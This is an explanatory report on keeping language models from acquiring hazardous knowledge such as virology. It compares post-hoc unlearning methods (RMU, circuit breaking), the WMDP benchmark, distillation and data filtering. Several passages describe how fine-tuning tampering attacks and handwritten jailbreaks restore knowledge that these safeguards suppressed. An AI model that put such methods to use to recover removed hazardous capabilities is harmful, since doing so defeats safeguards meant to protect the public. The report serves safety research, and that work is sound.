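# Preventing AI models from acquiring unwanted capabilities during training

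## How models acquire capabilities, and what acting in advance means

A large language model acquires its abilities by predicting text, and it learns something from nearly all the text it is trained on. Some of what it learns is unwanted, such as how to make a virus more transmissible or break into a computer network. Most research on this problem tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which is called machine unlearning. A smaller body of research tries to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge, using methods that act before or while it forms, or that make it hard for anyone to add later.

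### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training means running the model on real text, measuring the probability it gave the actual next token, and adjusting the parameters to raise that probability slightly.

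Shrink the model until it has a single parameter, w, and only two tokens to choose between. The text so far reads "The virus enters the cell by binding to a", the next token in the document is "receptor", and the only other candidate is "ribosome". Suppose the model computes the probability of "receptor" as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

and w starts at −1. Then p is about 0.27. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicted, is −ln p, or 1.31. It would be zero if the model had given "receptor" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The gradient is the slope of the loss: how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as the parameter changes. For this model it works out at p − 1, or −0.73, and the minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller loss. So the training step is

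new w = w − η × gradient = −1 + 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ −0.63

where η, the learning rate, is a step size that the developer picks (0.5 in this case). The probability of "receptor" rises to 0.35 and the loss falls to 1.06. The model has learned a very small amount of virology.

The developer can also add the gradient instead of subtracting it. This moves w to −1.37, lowers the probability to 0.20 and raises the loss to 1.59. Researchers call this gradient ascent, and some prevention methods are based on it.

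Real training applies the same idea to all the parameters at once, averages over many tokens, and uses an algorithm called an optimizer to adjust the size of each change. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the developer repeats the step over an enormous general corpus. Even small experiments use a lot of text. In *DETER*, a study of training against a subject during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 20 billion tokens for the largest. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase that starts from the pretrained parameters and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or rewards the answers that people prefer, so that the model follows instructions or specialises in a task. Anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it again.

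### Knowledge nobody chose to teach

Training updates a model's parameters by the same rule whether a sentence is about viral receptors or cricket. Developers choose sources rather than individual facts, and they never read most of the text. If a corpus contains virology papers, some knowledge of virology will lower the loss on it, so training favours learning it.

A model can also work out a fact that its training data doesn't state. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability, such as a route to a toxic chemical, by recombining harmless knowledge that it still has. They don't measure how often this happens, but the possibility is why deleting the obviously dangerous documents might not be enough.

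Fine-tuning does not reliably remove capabilities learned in pretraining. It adjusts the model's outward behaviour, so a model that has learned to decline questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can manage this problem by screening requests and answers, watching for abuse, and closing accounts. It can also offer a restricted model to the public and a full one to vetted virologists.

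An open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, comes with none of these controls. Users can run it on their own machines, remove any filter around it, and fine-tune it on whatever text they like, including text the developer tried to keep out of it. Fine-tuning quickly undoes safety training. A 2023 survey of the problem on the forum LessWrong cites work in which ten examples were enough. This has led to interest in tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives changes to the parameters after release. The developer can act only before publication, because it cannot recall the copies afterward.

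### From deleting records to removing subjects

The word "unlearning" entered computer science with a more modest purpose. In 2015 Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, asked how a system could honour a request to delete one person's data after that data had shaped a trained model. One motive was privacy. Another was security, since an attacker may have slipped false examples into a malware detector's training data. The third was usability. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend who searched for a television quiz show, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search.

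The obvious remedy is to remove the data and retrain from scratch, which works but is slow. Retraining one detector of malicious JavaScript took over a day on a real data set. Cao and Yang cut this to under a second by rewriting the learning algorithm to use only a few sums computed from the data. To remove a record, their system subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. This suits simpler kinds of machine learning, such as naive Bayes classifiers. A large neural network has no such sums, because each training step starts from parameters that all the earlier steps have shaped.

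Their standard of success has lasted better than their method. After unlearning, the system should operate as if the data had never existed.

Applying that standard to dangerous capabilities means targeting a subject, such as "virology that could help a bioterrorist", instead of the particular records listed in a privacy request. The subject has no clear boundary, and there is no list of the documents that teach it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most workable use of unlearning and capability control as a much harder one.

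*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a LessWrong post by the researcher Stephen Casper, is a survey that also sets out a research programme. It argues that models in high-stakes uses should know only what their application requires, and it describes two ways of scoping them down to that. In passive scoping, which works like a whitelist, the developer trains the model on the wanted task and leaves it incapable of everything else, either because it forgets the rest or because it never learned it. Active scoping works like a blacklist, in that the developer makes the model unlearn something specific, such as how to make novel pathogens. A model scoped against bioterrorism should still be able to pass a school-leaving biology exam.

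People discussed prevention from the start, though not under that name. scasper called the curation of training data "likely a very underrated safety technique", but cautioned that models can probably learn bad things from innocent-looking text, and that a model trained on strictly curated data may not be capable enough to be useful. A commenter under the post, aog, argued for acting early, asking why a developer who can trace hazardous knowledge to particular training examples shouldn't remove them before training.

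### The WMDP benchmark

In 2023 the programme lacked a common way to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied one. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The preprint describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each, of which 1,520 are on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (2024) has 3,668 questions. Academics and consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker would proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

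The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public exam on building bioweapons would itself be a manual. They instead cover precursors to that knowledge, components of it, and closely related material. The biology part asks about the history of bioweapons programmes, viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), and methods for reconstructing viruses. One sample question asks which mutation often arises when a laboratory adapts poliovirus to cell culture. The cybersecurity part covers the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to what the intruder does once inside. The questions are meant to exclude general biology and general computing, which a model should retain.

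To check that the proxy tracks the real thing, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. The models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker; a high score shows less, because knowing the facts is not the same as being able to put them together. (Multiple choice has weaknesses of its own as a test of prevention.)

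General-purpose models did well on it, scoring well above the 25% expected from guessing. On the biology questions, Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.5%, the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3%, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 81.6%. Scores on the cybersecurity questions were lower, between 43% and 52%.

The benchmark came with a post-hoc unlearning method, which the preprint calls CUT. CUT fine-tunes a finished model so that its internal activity on hazardous text becomes more like a novice's, while its activity on ordinary text stays the same. Zephyr-7B's score fell to 29.3% on the biology questions and dropped only 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But CUT removed introductory virology along with the hazardous kind. The model's MMLU virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing, while its college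 biology score hardly changed.

CUT also did not remove the knowledge permanently, although the Center for AI Safety's post announcing the dataset, *The WMDP Benchmark*, presents unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge from the model "altogether". The paper's appendix reports that when Li and colleagues applied CUT to another 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its performance on the cybersecurity questions came back. The appendix's main text says this fine-tuning used text covering knowledge the model was meant to keep, but the figure caption says it used text covering knowledge the model was meant to forget. The first would be more worrying, because it would mean that harmless text can restore hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues designed the method for models that stay behind a company's interface, and they said plainly that it did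 not stop relearning in open models.

### Four meanings of "unlearning before learning"

If unlearning after the fact is this easy to reverse, it makes sense to act sooner, and some researchers who do so still call it "unlearning". *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) contrasts its "preemptive" unlearning with the usual "retrospective" kind. Taken literally, the term is a contradiction, because a model cannot unlearn what it has not learned.

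The contradiction is mostly in the word "unlearning". Cao and Yang defined success by the end state, a system that works as if the data had never been there, and they expected faster methods to match the result of retraining without the data. A developer who leaves the data out from the beginning reaches that state directly. In other cases, the developer acts now to guard against fine-tuning that someone else may attempt later.

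The phrase can still mean four quite different things. Suppose a developer has a large corpus of biology text, some of it about virology, and wants a model that knows the rest of biology but not virology.

- Never show the material: the developer deletes the virology from the corpus before pretraining, so that no training step ever uses it.
- Confine its effect: the developer keeps the virology papers in the corpus but steers what the model learns from them into a reserved set of parameters, and deletes those parameters when training ends.
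- Train against it: at intervals during pretraining, the developer takes steps on virology papers in the reverse direction, so that the model gets worse at predicting them.
- Make later learning harder: before releasing the model, the developer conditions its parameters so that anyone who fine-tunes it on virology papers makes slow progress.

These are usually called filtering, localization, suppression during pretraining and preemptive unlearning, although usage varies and some authors call all of them "unlearning". In the example, virology is the target domain and the rest of biology is the retained domain. Actual experiments seldom target such a sensitive subject. They use a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for the dangerous one. For example, Glarou and Jaggi try to keep their models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology.

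*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, sorts these controls into three layers: the training data, the weights and internal representations, and the guardrails around a deployed system. Filtering belongs to the first layer, and the other three methods belong to the second. A developer who publishes the weights gives up the guardrails.

The methods also differ in who can use them. Filtering, localization and suppression all require control over pretraining, which few organisations have. Preemptive unlearning can start from a model that someone else has trained, but it only makes sense if that model does not know the target domain, or no longer does, because slowing the learning of something the model already knows achieves little. The methods can also be combined. Glarou and Jaggi first filter the medical documents out of their corpus, then use some of the discarded documents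 for the reverse steps in suppression.

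## The difference between lacking a capability and hiding it

A low test score does not show what caused it. After Li and colleagues applied CUT, Zephyr-7B did little better than guessing on the WMDP biology questions, and a model that had never read a biology paper might have scored about the same. But the two could behave very differently under fine-tuning, because the first may still hold the knowledge in its parameters, while the second has none to recover. Telling them apart requires a definition of absence that does not depend on test scores.

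### The reference model

The usual definition compares the treated model with a reference model. The reference model is a new model with the same architecture and training procedure, trained on the developer's corpus after everything about the target domain has been deleted. The treated model lacks capability in the target domain to the extent that nobody can tell it from the reference model by questioning it, inspecting its parameters or fine-tuning it.

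A reference model that was never trained on virology will still answer some virology questions correctly, because it can infer the answers from its training on cells, proteins and the immune system. A treated model that gets every virology question wrong is therefore no closer to this ideal than one that gets a few right, and it may be further away.

Building a reference model costs another pretraining run, so the experiments that include one tend to use small models.

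### Untraining and unlearning

A reference model depends on what the developer deletes before training it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different goals because they had two different deletions in mind.

D is the training data, A is the training procedure, and A(D) is the model that A produces from D. Because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, A(D) is strictly a distribution over possible models. U is the unlearning procedure, which is applied to the trained model and is meant to undo some of what the model learned. S is the forget set, the examples that the developer gives to U.

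Untraining undoes the effect of having trained on the examples in S, and nothing more. Its reference model is A(D∖S), where D∖S means everything in D except S. The formal definition comes from Neel and colleagues (2021), who called it unlearning, as nearly everyone did. It requires that, for every set R of possible parameter values,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

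No outcome may be much more likely under retraining than under the shortcut, or vice versa. The numbers ε and δ limit the difference. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.105, so an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical.

Unlearning, in the sense that Triantafillou and colleagues want to reserve for the word, removes a whole behaviour or concept. Call the behaviour B, and let S_full be all the examples of B in the training data. The developer usually has only some of them, so S is a subset of S_full. An unlearning procedure succeeds if

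U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full).

So the procedure has to use a handful of samples to produce the model that would have resulted if the developer had deleted every instance, including those the developer never found. Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch of a definition and leave it to others to choose a measure of "indistinguishable".

They illustrate the difference with a data set of shapes. The original model has trained on all of them and predicts all of them correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because the remaining data contains several other circles to learn from. It gets the star wrong, because there are few other stars. After perfect unlearning of the behaviour "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and every star wrong, including the ones outside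 the forget set, and still gets the other shapes right. (The illustration assumes that a model which had never seen a circle or a star would fail on all of them.)

The circles and the star differ in their memorization scores. An example's memorization score is the probability that a model predicts it correctly when it was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. If the star's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, its score is 0.7, and untraining it makes a large difference. If a circle's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.94, its score is 0.01, and leaving the model unchanged gives almost the same result as untraining the circle perfectly.

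In a dangerous subject such as virology, most textbook facts appear in many documents, so removing the influence of any one document changes very little. A common check on unlearning for privacy tries to infer whether particular documents were in the training data, but a model could pass it for every virology paper on the developer's list while still knowing virology from other papers. Triantafillou and colleagues cite an experiment by Goel and colleagues (2024) on corrupted training data, in which procedures built for untraining worked when the forget set held all the corrupted examples but failed catastrophically when it held only some of them.

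The same distinction applies to prevention. A developer who deletes a list of virology papers before pretraining gets exactly A(D∖S), the model trained on the data D without the listed papers S, which is perfect untraining. But the model will lack knowledge of virology only if the list was complete, or nearly so.

Some abilities don't come from any particular subset of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a model may learn from almost any image. Because there is no specific subset to leave out, there is no reference model to compare with, so they exclude such general capabilities from their definition.

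### Knowledge, capability and disposition

Removing a capability can mean removing certain facts from a model, its ability to do certain things, or its tendency to do them. These are different goals, and each has cases that are hard to classify.

Knowledge is the simplest to define. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask whether a model's parameters would be any different if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world where the year was 1949, and run the same training and the same unlearning there. If the information is truly gone, the resulting parameters should not differ in any predictable way from those in our world. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the trained parameters and U for the unlearning procedure, the mutual information is zero:

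I(U(θ); Y) = 0

It is harder to tell whether a model lacks a fact or is hiding it when the model can partly guess the fact. A model that has never read when the WHO was founded can still rule out the Middle Ages, because it knows what kind of organization the WHO is. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to questions that nobody could practically guess, such as whether the year was 1948 or 1949. Much dangerous knowledge is probably easier to guess than that, since a competent chemist can often work out the next step in a procedure.

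A capability is something a model can do when given a good prompt or some fine-tuning. Skills are hard to test for by this definition. For example, some WMDP questions show a piece of code and ask which inputs would make it return a certain value. Practice on a few of these probably helps with the rest, so if a model solves new ones after fine-tuning, the tester can't tell whether the fine-tuning recovered an existing skill or taught a new one. Deeb and Roger removed such questions from their data for this reason, and note that their method could not evaluate the unlearning of programming ability.

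A disposition is what a model tends to do by default. Refusal is one example, and it can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that a model made to unlearn the steps of a theft may also stop giving the steps for making a bomb. It seems more likely that the training weakened a general tendency to give harmful answers and left the model's knowledge of chemistry intact than that it removed knowledge about bombs, which no text in the forget set mentioned.

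### The argument for prevention

With these distinctions in hand, the case for acting early can be stated as an argument.

1. Post-hoc unlearning suppresses a capability and leaves much of it in the model's parameters.
2. A suppressed capability comes back cheaply.
3. A capability that the model never acquired does not come back cheaply.
4. So a developer who expects other people to modify the model should prevent the capability instead of removing it afterward.

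The conclusion applies mainly to open-weight models, and to closed models that customers can fine-tune or thieves might copy. For other models, hiding a capability well might be enough. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removing information, but they add that it is hard to know when information is hidden well enough. The claims about post-hoc unlearning are also based on existing methods, and a better method could make them false.

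### How RMU and circuit breaking work

The experiments repeatedly use two methods. Both change a model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next.

The first is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which later papers credit to Li and colleagues. The developer picks a layer, a random direction u of length 1, and a scale c. Training then pushes the activations for target-domain text toward the point c·u, whatever the text, while it holds the activations for retained text where they were. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets the method out in this form, and the loss can be written as

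L = ‖h(x_target) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(x_retained) − h₀(x_retained)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the original model for the same text, and α sets how heavily damage to the retained domain counts. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the original model produces (3, 4) for a sentence about viral receptors. If u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 10, the target point is (8, 6). Training reduces the squared distance to that point, which starts at 25 + 4 = 29. Once the distance reaches zero for all such sentences, the later layers receive (8, 6) for each of them, which carries no information about what the sentence says.

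RMU changes the parameters in only a few layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge, and proposes a more selective version. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one associated with truthfulness. On Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, the altered RMU still achieved unlearning and also raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This fits the idea that RMU redirects the model's activations on target-domain text rather than deleting what the model knows about the domain.

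Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also goes by the name of representation rerouting. It has no fixed destination. Its loss for harmful text is the cosine similarity between the new activation and the original one, counted as zero when negative:

L_harmful = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) gives a similarity of 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The training is meant to interrupt the internal process that leads to a harmful answer, so that the model breaks down partway through, however the user phrased the request.

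Both losses depend on what happens inside the model when it reads certain text. Neither measures whether the facts are still in the parameters, so the loss can be very low whether the facts are gone or the model still stores them but bypasses them.

### Recovering facts that nobody taught again

To find out whether a model lacks a capability or is hiding it, a tester could fine-tune the model on the target domain and see whether its score recovers. But the fine-tuning might teach the material again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on most of them, and test it on the rest. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining on the first fact restores the second, the second was still in the model's parameters.

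They did this mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, which they cut from 3,260 to 785 by removing overlapping ones. Each data set had five parts of 157 questions, four for retraining and one for testing. They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the target domain with ordinary training on the retained one. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained domain fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that unlearning would not remove only a style of question.

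The recovery rate is the treated model's accuracy on the withheld facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of facts. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model without the knowledge would still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. That is 81% of the original's margin over guessing, so the attack would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

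Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained domain fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered the withheld dates. They also retrained the RMU-treated Zephyr-7B model released by Li and colleagues, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

Deeb and Roger got the opposite result with two unlearning methods when they fine-tuned the model on invented people with random birth years and then unlearned those facts. Recovery rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%, close to what guessing would give, though RMU's was still high. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to undo than those of pretraining. If so, unlearning papers that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overstate how well their methods work on real ones. The evidence for this is thin. It comes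 from a single data set, and retraining did recover the birth years in an earlier version that accidentally contained duplicate names.

Another limit of the test is that it can show a fact is still in the model, but not that it is gone. If a withheld fact doesn't come back, the unlearning may have hidden each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some doesn't uncover others. To test this possibility, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers, so the information could not leave them, and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% for the "forgotten" people but was still 82% for others from the same list. Retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten people to 83%. The method can therefore find knowledge that has been hidden separately for each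 person, at least in this artificial case.

### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger's evidence mostly concerns whether the knowledge survives. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison of how easily an attacker can recover it. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hazardous biology knowledge and saved eight versions from each method at different stages, which made 65 models with one released by another team. They then attacked the models in eleven ways, five of which changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call model tampering, changed the activations or the parameters and included several kinds of fine-tuning.

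The table gives results for the best version of some of the methods. The three middle columns show the percentage of WMDP biology questions that the model answered correctly. MT-Bench measures the quality of long answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
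| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking appears to remove a capability very well until someone changes the model's parameters. Che and colleagues scored eight methods, with 1 meaning that the model guesses randomly on the target domain and loses no other abilities. Circuit breaking scored highest, at 0.96, but a tampering attack then raised the model's accuracy on the target domain to 66%, almost as high as the original model's. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, withstood the attacks best, but the model's MT-Bench score shows that it had also lost much of its ability to write. In general, Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

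It is less clear than in Deeb and Roger's experiments how much of this was recovery, because the fine-tuning attacks on the target domain used biology papers, which could have taught the models something new. Deeb and Roger had already argued that the number of fine-tuning steps means little without a baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model that never learned the subject would need. Che and colleagues had no such baseline, since no one has pretrained a copy of Llama 3 without biology. It would be surprising if 16 steps could teach such a model that much biology, but their experiment can't rule it out.

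Post-hoc unlearning does better against prompt attacks. Attackers using only prompts raised the circuit-breaking result from 26% to 28%. This is useful but incomplete protection for a model that stays on a company's servers. Deeb and Roger cite work in which handwritten jailbreaks got past RMU, even though it had withstood many automated attacks.

Newer methods try to make post-hoc unlearning last, and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* lists several. One disturbs the model's activations during unlearning so that the model learns to keep the target domain suppressed under attack. This is the latent adversarial training in the table, where it did not help RMU, since the combination started and ended higher than RMU alone. Another looks for parameter settings where small changes do not alter the model's behaviour much. A third, from Lang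 and colleagues (2026), simplifies the optimizer that carries out the unlearning. According to the gradient-sealing paper, all of these still suppress a known target at the time of release and do not directly control what later fine-tuning can do. This criticism is about how the methods work, and doesn't by itself show that each of them fails.

### A perfect imitation of ignorance

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a capability is gone when a post-hoc method seems, from the model's answers, to have worked perfectly. They used models small enough that they could also train the reference model, which they call an oracle.

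For their first target domain, Korean, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. For the second, multiplication and division, they used 300-million-parameter models, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction along with ordinary English.

They then trained the full model to imitate the oracle by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. The loss at each position in the text is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If there are only two tokens, and the teacher assigns them 0.8 and 0.2 while the student assigns them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19.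 It is zero only when their probabilities are identical.

The divergence between the two models' outputs fell close to zero on both the target and the retained domain, so the model that had learned Korean (the imitator) now produced nearly the same outputs as the one that never had (the oracle). Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and counted the best result for the attacker at each point. The imitator learned Korean much faster than the oracle, and the same happened with multiplication and division.

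Deeb and Roger, and Che and colleagues, showed that particular unlearning methods leave knowledge in the model. Lee and colleagues provided the most direct evidence that unlearning hides knowledge, by showing that a model trained to match a reference model's outputs almost perfectly can still retain the knowledge it was meant to lose. Training a model toward the right outputs is therefore probably not enough to remove knowledge, however closely the outputs match.

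They also trained a second student on the oracle's outputs, starting from random parameters. It ended up behaving much like the first student, but when they fine-tuned it on the target domain, Korean, it learned at about the oracle's pace. Both students had the same teacher, but the second started with no ability in Korean and so had no advantage in learning it.

### What "does not come back" means

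These results support the claim that an attacker needs more training to teach a model a capability it never acquired than to recover one it is hiding. The oracle did still learn Korean when Lee and colleagues trained it on Korean text, but it took longer.

The value of the head start depends on what data the attacker has. In an extreme case, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented people, trained it on most of their birthdays, and tested it on the others. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Fine-tuning on some of the birthdays could not recover the rest, because they were in neither the model nor the training data. An attacker who already had all the birthdays could teach them to the model.

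The gradient-sealing paper gives an example, using a version of Qwen3.5-2B that had never trained on the facts about 20 invented authors. Applying the suppression method RMU in advance, using other facts about the same authors, did not stop the model from learning new ones. After fine-tuning on the new facts, its extraction strength, a measure of how well it reproduces them, rose from 0.032 to 0.257. With NPO, another suppression method, it rose from 0.112 to 0.326. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen is more likely to have some of the relevant papers than all of them, and so falls between these cases.

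### Removal or prevention?

No developer would normally have an oracle to copy, since anyone who had one could release it. Lee and colleagues therefore used a model that developers can make, which is the original model after ordinary post-hoc unlearning. In their procedure, called Unlearn-and-Distill, they first suppress the target domain with gradient difference, RMU, or a method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads target-domain text. They then train a randomly initialized student to imitate the resulting model.

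The quality of the student depends on the teacher. MaxEnt produced a good teacher. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would get by giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, and it barely changed the loss on English. The students relearned the target domains much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. RMU produced a worse teacher in arithmetic. The teacher's accuracy fell from 87.5% to about 62% on addition and subtraction and was still 6.8% on multiplication and division, and its student was easier to reteach.

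Half of the text the students trained on was Korean. But they were learning to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the actual next token, and for Korean text those probabilities contained almost no information about Korean. A model can evidently process a billion tokens of a language and still learn little of it if the training signal contains nothing to learn.

This procedure can be called removal or prevention, depending on whether one tracks the company's system or the student's parameters. The company starts with a system that knows Korean and ends with one that doesn't, which sounds like removal. But the student's parameters never held the capability in any substantial form. For the argument about prevention, it makes more sense to go by the parameters, because an attacker would download and fine-tune those. On that view, Lee and colleagues have found a way to train a second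 network that doesn't acquire the knowledge, using the first as a filter, rather than a way to erase knowledge from a network.

That supports the claim that the absence of a capability is durable, but it weakens the practical conclusion that developers must act before pretraining. A developer who took no precautions can still end up with a model that lacks capability in the target domain. Doing so requires close to a second pretraining run, and somebody could steal the first model, which has the dangerous capability. However, the developer needs to label very little data. Unlearning used examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

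Lee and colleagues also tried to lower the price, and here the line between removal and prevention blurs. Their cheaper method, UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of from random parameters:

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a parameter of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. When α is 0, the student is the unlearned model, and when α and β are both 1, it is a random start. Between these, the more of the old model the developer destroyed, the harder the student was to reteach and the longer it took to repair. For Korean, each increase in resistance required about the same amount of additional computation. At its strongest, UNDO was as durable as training on filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much computation. That figure leaves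 out the computation needed to train the original model, so a developer who has not trained anything yet would use less by filtering.

The method has not yet shown the same advantage on a realistic target. Lee and colleagues tested it on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. It made the model harder to reteach than MaxEnt or RMU alone did, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to reteaching and general ability. They also could not damage the model heavily and still repair it. With α at 0.25, MMLU accuracy went from 55% to 49% after repair, and with α at 0.6 it stayed at 25%, the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little data and computing power. They repaired the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train it, while the small models had needed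 20 to 35% of their original training data at α = 0.6. They expect a company with the full corpus to do better, which is plausible, but they did not test this in their WMDP experiments.

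## Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer who deletes everything about the target domain before pretraining gets the reference model itself rather than an imitation of it. Deleting everything is difficult because a web corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents that nobody has sorted by subject. Research on filtering therefore focuses mostly on how to find the material, how much harmless text is removed with it, and how much a model can learn from what the filter misses.

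Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it or how well the filtering worked. They ran their own experiment and published the details, code and trained models. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, while other open studies of filtering at the time had stopped at about 2 billion.

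### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues targeted the biology that WMDP's questions cover, such as virology and methods for reconstructing viruses. They trained their models in two phases. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of English web text, in about 410 million documents. In the shorter second phase, called annealing, they reset the learning rate and trained on 50 billion tokens of better and more specialised text, with a large share of scientific papers. They filtered the data for both phases in one or two stages.

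The first stage is a list of 6,178 terms, and the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (2026) explains how the researchers made it. Li and colleagues had assembled 24,453 papers on hazardous biology to go with WMDP. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, processed 15,231 of these papers and extracted scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in ordinary writing. In a second round, it classified each term by whether the term alone related to biological risk. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The final list includes "filoviruses" and "viral evolution", but also "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics".

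Searching for such terms takes very little compute. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. On a test set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision).

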